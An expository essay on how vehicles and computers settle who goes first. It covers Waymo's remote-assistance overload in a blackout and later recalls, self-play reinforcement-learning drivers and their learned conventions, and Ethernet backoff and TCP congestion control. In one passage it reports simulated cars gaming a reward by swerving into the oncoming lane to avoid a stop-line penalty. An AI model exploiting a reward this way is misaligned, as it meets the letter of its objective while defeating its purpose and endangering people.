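Asking for approval is a sensible rule for a single car that is unsure about a junction, because a short wait does little harm and a mistake could cause a crash. But the remote staff can answer only so many requests at once, so the cars compete for the staff's attention as well as for the junction.

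Suppose 800 cars are driving, each has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute, and the staff can answer 16 requests a minute. If the cars run into difficulty independently, about eight requests arrive per minute. More than 16 arrive in fewer than one in 200 minutes, so the staff can nearly always keep up.

A blackout gives all the cars the same problem at once. Suppose it raises each moving car's chance of asking for help to 3% per minute. The cars send 24 requests in the first minute, and the queue keeps growing until about 267 cars, a third of the fleet, are waiting. The 533 cars still moving then send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them, but a new request takes nearly 17 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

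These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has per remote operator, and they ignore how stopped cars obstruct each other. But they show why a margin that seems ample on ordinary days can disappear when the requests have a common cause. Programs that all retry a busy online service at the same moment create a similar surge.

Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem, since each car can follow its instructions while the queue of requests grows. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. With more cars on the road, the same checks produced more requests than the staff could handle.

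The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may need to free one car before another can move, and first come, first served doesn't ensure that they do. Smith thinks this is hard to manage if the company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. He also speculates that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. The company later told city supervisors that it had set up a form of triage, which fits his speculation but doesn't confirm it.

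The hotline for first responders had its own queue, but Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests had delayed answers there too. This delay was particularly harmful because a call from a dispatcher whose ambulance is stuck behind a car is much more urgent than a car's request for help at a junction.

### Waymo's fix and the city's objections

Waymo made two changes aimed at the surge. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" when they come to a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

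One human decision thus replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones. This is better than hiring more operators because the number of decisions no longer grows with the number of cars. But the cars still need a working connection to receive the message, and Smith notes that a blackout could also take down wireless networks. The instruction may also be wrong for particular junctions. During the December outage, police had to direct traffic at some of them, and a car there should follow the officer instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop.

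The city's objections are mostly about planning and disclosure. It asked the commission to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. It also wanted the companies to disclose the number, length and location of stoppages. The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

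In its January filing, Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address. But at a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo manager Sam Cooper, asked about the hotline delays, conceded that "we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The two sides agreed at the hearing that Waymo relied too much on first responders to move its cars. Firefighters blocked by one first try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo knew of two cases of first responders moving its cars during the outage, while the city had records of at least four.

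The city has the stronger case on disclosure. The risk that the queue will overflow depends on the number of cars, how often they send requests and how quickly staff answer. Outsiders can't judge that risk from a car's driving record.

### Three cars on a dead-end street

Two weeks before the blackout, a jam formed involving only Waymos. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral* describes a video, posted on 6 December 2025, of two Waymos stuck in the middle of a street and a third, coming downhill, that cannot get past. A resident trying to leave his garage called it a "Waymo standoff". A man in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with it.

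Waymo said that two of the cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on the dead-end street. They may have stopped because of that contact, although it looks like a deadlock in which each was yielding to the other. The third car may have had no room to pass, even if it would otherwise have gone first.

The incident is still surprising because all three cars belonged to one company. Strangers at a junction have to guess each other's intentions, but Waymo could in principle tell its own cars what order to go in, or have one back up while the others wait. The video doesn't show whether Waymo had a system for this. It also isn't evidence that identical software makes cars mirror each other's choices. Experiments on copies of one language model test that more directly.

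### When a person directs the traffic

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole fleet. One concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand, because the cars had failed to stay stopped for an officer's signals.

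Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) briefly describes a collision that preceded that recall. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The car seems not to have treated the order to stop as still in force. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

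An officer directing traffic is an arbiter whose instructions override rules and custom. Those instructions remain in force even when a passing truck hides the officer, so a car told to stop should stay stopped. In the blackout, cars made the opposite mistake and kept waiting at dark signals when no answer came from an operator. A car that has lost contact with an arbiter therefore needs to remember whether it has already received an instruction. If nobody has told it to stop and the only problem is that an operator is slow to answer, it can usually follow the rules for a four-way stop.

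It may also be unclear who counts as an arbiter. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeys anyone who waves is easy to misdirect, but one that obeys only uniformed officers may ignore a bystander who is sensibly clearing a jam.

Some of Waymo's cars had earlier stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then driven on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and some cars apparently drove on to get out of the bus's way. But a driver yields to a stopped school bus by staying put, so that children can cross. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after the company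 deployed it.

### The freeway suspension

The second November recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on a freeway in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

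No sign tells drivers to stay behind the patrol car. Hogan recalls being confused the first time this happened to him, but he slowed down because he could see that the officer didn't want him to race. Drivers at an all-way stop make the same kind of inference when another car creeps forward, although the patrol car also has legal authority.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The department called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard", mainly because its cars kept entering active construction zones, KQED reports in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The cars had also done this in May, and earlier restrictions and corrections had not prevented a repeat. After the ban, Waymo stopped using freeways in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*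 that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026.

The department will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The cars could still drive on city streets, including through junctions where police direct traffic.

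## Simulated drivers that learn right of way by trial and error

Records of human driving include barging as well as courtesy, so some researchers train simulated cars without that data. The cars get a reward for reaching their destinations and have to learn by trial and error how to share the road. If they learn to give way, developers may not need to program right-of-way rules. But the cars may learn to go in a different order from the one human drivers expect.

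In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to favour actions that led to more reward. It learns a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each has to deal with others whose behaviour keeps changing. Driving researchers mostly use self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars. At first the cars move at random and crash. As the policy improves, each car trains among cars that drive better.

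### Laws designed in advance

An older approach is to write the traffic laws before the agents meet. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could plan for every encounter, and if the robots had to negotiate each time or appeal to a central controller, they might do little else. The paper proposes laws that every programmer would obey and could count on the others to obey.

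In one worked example, robots move on a square grid. If they can't sense each other, they can avoid collisions by all circulating along one winding route that passes through every point. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot then needs 9,999 moves to reach the point just behind it.

Robots that can sense their neighbours can do much better. Under the second law, they travel between areas of the grid on one-way lanes, and the first to reach a junction goes first. If two arrive together, the robot on a column goes before the robot on a row. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that if robots only give way to the right, they soon deadlock, as four cars do when they reach an all-way stop together.

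Designed laws work only if agents obey them, and Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. The winding route is a likely example, because a robot could save thousands of moves by cutting across. The junction rule is more stable, since a robot that goes out of turn is likely to crash.

Conventions can also emerge without a designer. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau modelled agents that repeatedly play a game with different members of a population and learn from their own results. They were particularly interested in whether all the agents settle on the same outcome when a game has several equally good ones.

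The crossing game shows why a population might do so. Suppose a share *q* of drivers let the vehicle on the right go first, and the rest let the vehicle on the left go first. Two drivers with the same rule average 1.5. Two with different rules both go in half their meetings and both wait in the other half, so they average −5. The average payoffs are therefore:

- right-first driver: 1.5*q* − 5(1 − *q*)
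- left-first driver: 1.5(1 − *q*) − 5*q*

The right-first driver does better whenever *q* is above one half. Even a slight majority makes its rule work better, so drivers who learn from results switch to it and the majority grows. The payoffs are the same for right and left, so chance decides which rule spreads.

### Crowded roads and poor visibility

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, studied the conditions in which simulated cars develop road rules. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. A collision between two cars penalised both, whoever was at fault. Training maximised the total reward of all the cars, so they were not purely selfish.

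Each car detected its surroundings up to 50 metres away using a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances. The researchers made the lidar less reliable by randomly deleting some readings. They also varied the number of cars.

The paper reports that the simulated drivers learned seven behaviours: obeying traffic signals, keeping to lanes, leaving a junction in order of arrival, signalling to the car behind, separating fast and slow traffic, keeping a safe distance and slowing for pedestrians. Crowding and poor visibility strengthened several of these behaviours. A lone car had no reason to obey a signal, but cars trained in denser traffic ran fewer red lights. Cars with worse sensors also ran fewer, because a car that can see the whole junction can often cross safely on red.

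Lanes followed a similar pattern. With few cars, the drivers circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, but with eight they kept to the right in two lanes. Deleting a quarter or half of the lidar readings made the lanes more distinct, but when three quarters were deleted, the cars learned poorly. This means that the less a car can see, the more it gains from other cars being predictable, up to a point.

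Some of these rules differ from human ones. The signal had three numerical values instead of colours, so the researchers watched the trained cars to find out which value they treated as green. On a simulated highway, the faster cars ended up on the right, whereas the fast lane is on the left in countries that drive on the right.

The evidence for right of way is weaker. The cars respected order of arrival more often as they learned, and did so 85% of the time by the end of training. This doesn't show that any car yielded, because two cars that drive through at the same speed leave in the order they arrived even if neither notices the other. The junction also had signals, so a car that arrived first at a red light might rightly leave second.

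### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple later tried the same idea on a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They built a simulator called Gigaflow that ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users travelled 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The computing cost less than $8,000.

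One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but the researchers gave each road user a different mix of priorities. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. None could see another's destination or priorities, so they had to respond to how the others moved. The researchers wrote penalties for running red lights and stop signs into the reward, but they did not specify who should go first when two cars met.

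The cars were slow to learn to merge. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After a billion steps of experience, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After five billion, they had begun to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed, which looks like starvation. By 100 billion, every car got through reliably. Self-play can correct this starvation because the same policy drives in every lane and learns from both the failures on the left and the successes on the right.

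The trained policy also adjusted to what others did. When the researchers made an oncoming car give way, the policy turned left across that car's path, and when the oncoming car kept going, the policy waited. In another test, three streams of traffic merged into one without signals, and after a trillion training steps all the cars succeeded reliably.

The policy beat the best earlier results on three standard benchmarks without training on any of them. On the benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both its fault and avoidable. In a simulation where every driver was a copy of the policy set to put safety first, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with drivers unlike themselves.

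These benchmarks are a weak test of precedence. In the one based on Waymo's recordings, the other cars followed the paths of real drivers, but a formula set their speed, mainly by keeping a gap to the car ahead. Going or waiting is largely a matter of speed, so these cars didn't reproduce how human drivers decide between them. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that a rule-based program could do very well on another of the three, nuPlan, by following its lane and checking for collisions.

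Other traffic also matters less to training if the tests require little negotiation. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car as the only learner on the road and found no consistent advantage for self-play across six evaluations.

### Giving way to the wrong car

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of their city, where they hope to deploy the result. They tested precedence directly in 63 situations where a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way.

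No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road yielded to the one on the side road. Hiding the line from the cars changed which one yielded in only one of the 63 cases. The cars reliably settled who went first, but apparently by some difference other than the line. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and might not brake when it pulled out.

The reward gave the cars no reason to learn the legal rule. Sisask and colleagues did not penalise crossing the line, because a driver may legally cross it when nobody is coming. They want to reward proper yielding but have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

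The cars treated stop signs in much the same way. The researchers reviewed 117 violations on a benchmark and found that in 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The first group resembles the rolling stops for which Tesla had to recall its software.

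Even an explicit penalty can fail to produce the intended behavior. The cars lost reward for crossing the stop line at a red signal, but the line covered only their own lane, so some swerved into the oncoming lane to drive around it. Cars also sometimes deadlocked when one moved out to overtake and met another coming the other way. Both braked, and then neither did anything to clear the road.

The Tartu policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one in the precedence tests had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. More training might have helped, but Distelzweig and colleagues found that longer training isn't enough by itself. They trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps, testing them along the way. With a simple reward, the drivers almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves. Among rule-based cars, their collision rate was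 about ten times higher and did not steadily improve.

The researchers also tested different drivers in 1,000 scenes that required a lot of interaction. The scores below are out of 100, and a driver got zero for any scene where it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal.

| Driver | Among self-play cars | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
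| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Imitation of human driving | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| Rule-based | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

Replayed drivers are harder to deal with because they repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. Even so, the imitation driver got its best score among them, while the self-play driver lost a third of its score. The self-play driver still scored slightly higher than the imitation driver, so it had learned a good deal about driving in general as well as how to drive with copies of itself.

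Distelzweig and colleagues think Gigaflow's varied priorities are an effective but resource-intensive answer to this problem. They also found that, among rule-based cars, a self-play driver set to be cautious crashed slightly more often than one with normal settings, perhaps because it hesitated in dense traffic.

### Choosing the convention already in use

Self-play works well in chess or Go because one player's gain is the other's loss. If training reaches an equilibrium in such a game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy. But driving has many equilibria, and a strategy from one may fail badly among drivers who follow another.

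*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) demonstrated this with ten agents moving around a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. The researchers raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving.

The researchers repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. Both conventions earned high rewards, but an agent from a left-driving run did worse when driving among nine agents from a right-driving run. Testing agents from separate training runs together is called cross-play.

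In the crossing game, a driver who lets the left go first averages −5 per meeting if everyone else lets the right go first. A driver who always waits averages 0.5, because half the time the other driver goes and half the time both are stuck. A newcomer should therefore wait until it is about 85% sure which convention the others follow.

The newcomer may become that sure quickly. Suppose both conventions seem equally likely at first and local drivers follow theirs 90% of the time. After seeing one crossing, the newcomer can be 90% sure which convention they follow. If a second crossing fits the same convention, it can be nearly 99% sure. Learning to drive by copying takes far more data, because the learner also needs examples of how to steer and control its speed in every kind of situation.

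Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two kinds of learning. Their agents trained by self-play, but also had a small sample of situations from the group they were going to join, with the action that an agent had taken in each. The training objective for agent *i* was to maximise

expected reward + λ Σ log π*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*),

where π*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that its policy gives to the observed action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets how much the sample counts. A policy that gives an observed action a probability of 50% loses 0.7λ, while one that gives it 1% loses 4.6λ. Self-play still teaches the agent to drive, and the sample steers it towards the existing convention.

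In the traffic game, the newcomer needed only 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, to earn nearly as much as if it had trained with the group from the start. Agents that only imitated the same 20 observations did badly.

The sample works by changing which convention learning leads to. Each convention has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, in a simplified class of games, correcting the starting policy to match observations of a convention never shrinks that convention's basin, and that the right observation enlarges it.

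Adding observations of other agents to self-play can even help agents reach a better convention than they would find alone. In a hunting game, an agent could gather plants for 1 point each, or two agents could catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play alone never produced joint hunting, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still bad at it. Training often produced joint hunting when it included a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted.

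The method assumes that the group already has one stable convention. That is reasonable for keeping left or right, but right of way is less uniform, as the interviews with New York drivers showed. A sample from such a city would have to cover more cases, and its drivers might disagree.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied a similar idea to real traffic recordings. They first trained a driver to imitate a small amount of human data from Waymo, then trained a second driver by self-play, with a penalty for straying from what the imitator would do in the same situation. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

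The researchers tested the simulated drivers on 10,000 new scenes, both among replayed human drivers and among copies of themselves. For comparison, they tested a strong imitation model that learned from 52 days of human driving.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions among replayed drivers | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
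| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours did no better. The imitation model, which had learned what people do without practising among cars that react, did reasonably well among replayed drivers but often crashed into copies of itself.

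The human data also made the drivers less hurried. They took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone, and the videos show them leaving larger gaps and yielding at intersections. Their at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

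*SPACeR* (2025) used a much larger model of human driving to guide self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) started from a policy that imitates human driving, adapted it from Boston to Singapore, and tested the results by cross-play, which mixes drivers from separate training runs. The mixed drivers did about as well together as copies of one driver did, which shows that the runs hadn't each produced a private convention. The result is weaker evidence that the drivers had learned Singapore's conventions, because they all started from the same imitation policy.

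*TerraZero* (2026) objects that penalizing departures from human behaviour ties self-play to recorded driving and keeps it from exploring other ways to drive. That is a real drawback if the aim is to drive better than people do. But even a clever new rule about who goes first is dangerous unless other drivers know it. A developer could perhaps let the car improve freely on human steering and braking, but keep it close to local custom when someone else is waiting to go.

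An agent might also learn several conventions and choose between them after meeting its partner. *ConventionPlay* (2026) allows for such adaptive policies in its definition of a convention. At a junction, however, a car may have only a second or two to recognise the local convention.

### What replayed drivers can't show

Simulations are becoming more like real driving in some ways. Sisask and colleagues assumed that a car detects everything around it perfectly, but *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained policies to drive from camera images and reported that their skills transfer to real-world observations. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different ways of moving and different rewards, whereas Gigaflow's pedestrians moved by the same equations as its cars.

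Simulating how people respond is harder. Replayed drivers repeat what they did in the original recording, even if the test car stops to let them go or creeps forward to claim its turn. The test can therefore show whether a car fits around human movements, but not whether people would understand the car's movements. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their results would carry over to real roads. In their 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of those collisions happened because a replayed car cut in and left almost no room to avoid it.

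Replayed drivers also cannot learn from experience, so a policy that yields at the right moments in 10,000 recorded scenes could still be easy to exploit once the drivers around it learn how it behaves.

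## Computers sharing one network link

Computers have been yielding to one another on shared links since the 1970s, mostly with no arbiter. On a shared cable or radio channel, only one computer can send at a time, so the computers have to settle who goes first. On the wider internet, many computers can send through the same link at once, but together they can overload it, so a computer yields by sending more slowly.

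### Backing off after a collision

Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs built the first Ethernet at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, joining about 100 computers along a kilometre of cable. Every message travelled the whole cable, and two messages sent at once garbled each other. In *Ethernet* (1976), they explain that they did not use a central controller because it could fail and all traffic would have had to wait for it.

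An Ethernet computer listens before it sends and waits while another is sending. Collisions occur when two computers start at almost the same moment, usually because both were waiting for the same message to end. Each detects the clash and stops. Hayes and Molle (1995), in *Solving Capture in Switched Two-Node Ethernets by Changing Only One Node*, set out what the standard then requires for each packet, the unit in which computers send data:

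1. The computer adds one to its count of failed attempts. If the count reaches 16, it gives up on the packet.
2. It picks a random whole number from 0 to 2*ᵏ* − 1, where *k* is the count. The range stops growing when *k* reaches 10.
3. It waits that number of slots. A slot is the time needed to send 512 bits, or about 51 microseconds on a 10-megabit Ethernet.
4. It waits for silence and tries again. If the packet gets through, the count for the next one starts at zero.

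After two computers' first collision, each picks 0 or 1. Half the time they pick different numbers, and the one with 0 starts while the other hears it and waits. If they pick the same number, they collide again and choose from 0 to 3, this time picking different numbers three times in four. Only one pair in 64 picks the same number three times in a row.

In binary exponential backoff, computers whose transmissions collide each wait a random time before retrying, which breaks the tie. The range of possible waits doubles after each repeated collision, adjusting the wait to the number of computers trying to send. A computer on the cable can't count the others, but repeated collisions suggest that there are many.

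Wi-Fi still uses the same method and also adds a random wait before first attempts. Yousefi, Wilhelmi and Bellalta (2026), in *Is Collision-Free Backoff Worth It in Wi-Fi?*, simulated 30 stations that always had something to send. With the doubling switched off, 97% of attempts collided and the network carried 262 megabits per second. Switching it on raised that to 519 megabits per second, though 53% of attempts still collided.

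A network can work well with so many collisions if computers spend much less time contending for the link than using it. The simulated stations first sent a short request for the channel, so a collision took about a ninth as long as a successful transmission. Metcalfe and Boggs had similarly calculated that with 256 computers all waiting to send, an Ethernet cable spends 98% of its time carrying useful data if packets are 4,096 bits long, but only about 37% if they are 48 bits long.

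### The capture effect

Ethernet's rule has a flaw that appears when only a few busy computers share the cable. After one computer transmits successfully, its count of failures resets to zero, but the losing computer's count stays the same.

Suppose A and B collide once and A wins the draw. They collide again when A tries to send its next packet and B retries its first. A's count is now 1, so it picks 0 or 1, while B's is 2, so it picks from 0 to 3. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A has the lower number in five, B has it in one, and two are ties, so A is five times as likely as B to win. If A wins and they collide over its next packet, it is 13 times as likely to win, and if that happens again, 29 times. Hayes and Molle say the winner has captured the network.

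B is following the rule correctly. It treats repeated collisions as a sign that many computers are competing for the link, but it keeps colliding with the same one. In Hayes and Molle's simulation of a heavily loaded two-computer network, the winner sent 214 packets in a row on average before the other got one through. The first packet in the loser's queue waited about 47 milliseconds on average, and waits of several tenths of a second were not uncommon.

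Over a longer period the two computers did equally well, because B eventually got through and captured the network in turn. Average waiting times hide the problem because each run has one packet that waits a long time and hundreds that hardly wait. According to Hayes and Molle, a well-known earlier experiment on a real Ethernet missed the effect because it reported only the average.

Capture also lets the cable carry more data, because the computers contend less often. In *A New Binary Logarithmic Arbitration Method for Ethernet*, Molle (1994) estimated that a crowded network sending the smallest packets can use about 37% of its capacity if every packet has to win a contest, 54% if each winner sends two packets, and 90% if each winner sends 16. Each doubling of the number of packets per win adds less capacity and makes the other computers wait longer, so Molle recommended letting a winner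 send several packets but not keep the cable for long.

Hayes and Molle found a way to restore turns by changing only one of the two computers. The modified computer counts the other's failed attempts. It retries immediately after every collision, which drives up the count, until the count reaches a set limit. Then it stays silent and lets the other computer use the cable for as long as it just did. They compare it to a judge who talks over an interrupting lawyer and then lets the lawyer speak. In their simulations this ended capture, but it relied on knowing exactly how the other computer would back off, and a selfish designer could use the same knowledge to keep the cable.

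Ramakrishnan (2005) recalled in *TCP Local Area Normal behaviour?* that Digital Equipment had built another remedy into its Ethernet chips. The problem later became less relevant on wired networks because the computers at both ends of a link could send at the same time. Wireless devices still have to share a channel.

### What backoff cannot guarantee

Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026) proved in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* that no schedule of waits will always clear the backlog, as David Aldous had conjectured in 1987. In their model, new messages keep arriving at random, and each acts as a new sender that has no information except how many times it has collided. However slowly the messages arrive and however the waits grow, the system is unstable, meaning that the expected time until the queue is next empty is infinite.

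Real Ethernets avoid this by dropping a packet after 16 collisions and by having each computer queue its packets and try to send only the first, which limits how many packets compete for the link. The choice of waits matters more once there are queues. Goldberg and Lapinskas cite an older proof by Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff that waits growing as a power of the number of collisions can then handle any load below the link's capacity. Doubling the wait after each collision becomes unstable at loads above half the capacity if there are enough computers.

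Another approach, proposed several times for Wi-Fi, is for a station that has just sent data successfully to wait a fixed number of slots before its next attempt, instead of a random number. Stations that have settled into different slots can then take turns without colliding. Yousefi and colleagues found that this added at most 6.3% to throughput, even when every station always had data to send. With more realistic traffic, stations kept running out of data and losing their place in the rotation, and they went back to waiting a random number of slots at least 93% of the time.

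One of these schemes did worse than ordinary backoff on a quiet network. After a collision, both stations reused their fixed waits, which were usually identical when there was little traffic, so they collided again. About 19% of attempts failed, compared with about 8% under the other schemes. Equal turns also worked badly for some devices. In one test, the access point, which connects the stations to the internet, carried half of all traffic but got the channel no more often than any single station, and its packets had the longest delays.

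### Adding slowly and halving

Data crossing the internet passes through routers, which hold packets in a queue when they arrive faster than the next link can carry them. If the queue is full, the router drops new arrivals. Philip, Seshan and colleagues write in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that most internet providers forward packets in order of arrival. Under this rule, a computer that sends twice as many packets as another gets twice as much of the link, unlike a car at an all-way stop, which gets one turn.

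The senders therefore have to limit their own rates, which they do through congestion control. In the classic version, a sender keeps raising its rate by a small fixed amount while its packets arrive, and halves the rate when some go missing. It doesn't need any information about the link's capacity or how many others are using it.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, showed why senders that follow such a rule end up with equal shares. Suppose A and B share a link that can carry 100 units, and A starts with 80 and B with 20. When the link overloads, both halve. They then add equal amounts until it is full again. (In practice they go slightly over 100 before they notice.)

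To measure how even the shares are, Chiu and Jain use an index now named after Jain. For *n* senders with rates *x*₁ to *xₙ*, it is

(Σ*xᵢ*)² / (*n* Σ*xᵢ*²).

It equals 1 when all the rates are equal and 1/*n* when one of the *n* senders gets all the capacity. For shares of 80 and 20, it is 100² / (2 × (80² + 20²)) = 10,000 / 13,600, or 0.735.

| | A | B | Gap | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
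| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.735 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.735 |
| Both add 25 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 0.917 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 | 0.917 |
| Both add 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 0.978 |

Halving both shares halves the gap between them, because A gives up more than B, and adding equal amounts leaves the gap unchanged. The index depends on the ratio between the shares, which halving doesn't change, so it rises only in the adding step. After one more round the shares are 53.75 and 46.25.

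Other simple rules don't equalize the shares. If A sends at 80 and B at 20, and both subtract 10 when the link overloads and add 10 when it has room, the gap between them stays at 60. If they halve and double their rates instead, A always sends four times as much as B. Chiu and Jain found that adding to increase and multiplying to decrease reaches equal shares fastest among rules in which each sender adds a constant to its rate, multiplies it by a constant, or does both.

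### What the scheme depends on

The proof assumes that all senders get feedback about an overload at the same moment and respond at the same pace. In practice, a sender whose data travels a shorter distance gets feedback sooner and can increase its rate more often. Suppose A adds two units for every one that B adds. When both halve their rates, they free 50 units. A takes two thirds of those, and the shares settle at about 67 and 33. Chiu and Jain warned that they could not guarantee convergence when feedback times differ greatly. Philip and colleagues note that the method still gave predictable results under common conditions and rarely left a sender with nothing.

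It also depends on everyone slowing down. If A never does and the shares start at 80 and 20, B halves its share to 10, and each computer then adds 5, half of what B gave up. That gives 85 and 15, and the next round gives 88.75 and 11.25. By slowing down, B loses a quarter of its share to A every round.

A selfish sender might therefore stop slowing down. *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* describes an analysis by Akella and colleagues of a version of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. In that analysis, if senders could choose how much to cut their rates after losing a packet, the only equilibrium would be for nobody to cut them at all. The network would probably then collapse under the load. The paper suggests this has not happened because, with many senders, each may gain too little from refusing to slow down to bother.

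Philip and colleagues offer more practical reasons. For many years nearly all senders used the congestion control built into their operating systems. Large companies now write their own, but they want to avoid bad publicity, and they expect their competitors to hold back only if they do the same. A company's own connections also compete with each other. But its engineers earn praise for making its service faster, and they may not check the effect on anyone else's traffic.

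### BBR and CUBIC

The two most common methods on web servers today are CUBIC and BBR. CUBIC slows down when packets go missing, though it cuts its rate by less than half. BBR, which Google released in 2016, estimates how fast the link can deliver data and how long a packet takes when there is no queue, and sets its rate from those estimates. The first version largely ignored lost packets, which helped on wireless links because they often lose packets even when there is no congestion.

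*Model-Based Insights on the Performance, Fairness, and Stability of BBR* (2022) models what happens when several senders using the first version of BBR meet at a router with a short queue. They share the link equally, but together they send more than it can carry, so up to a fifth of their packets are lost. BBR senders don't slow down in response to these losses, but CUBIC senders do. Self-play drivers had a similar weakness in that they did well among copies of themselves but worse among others.

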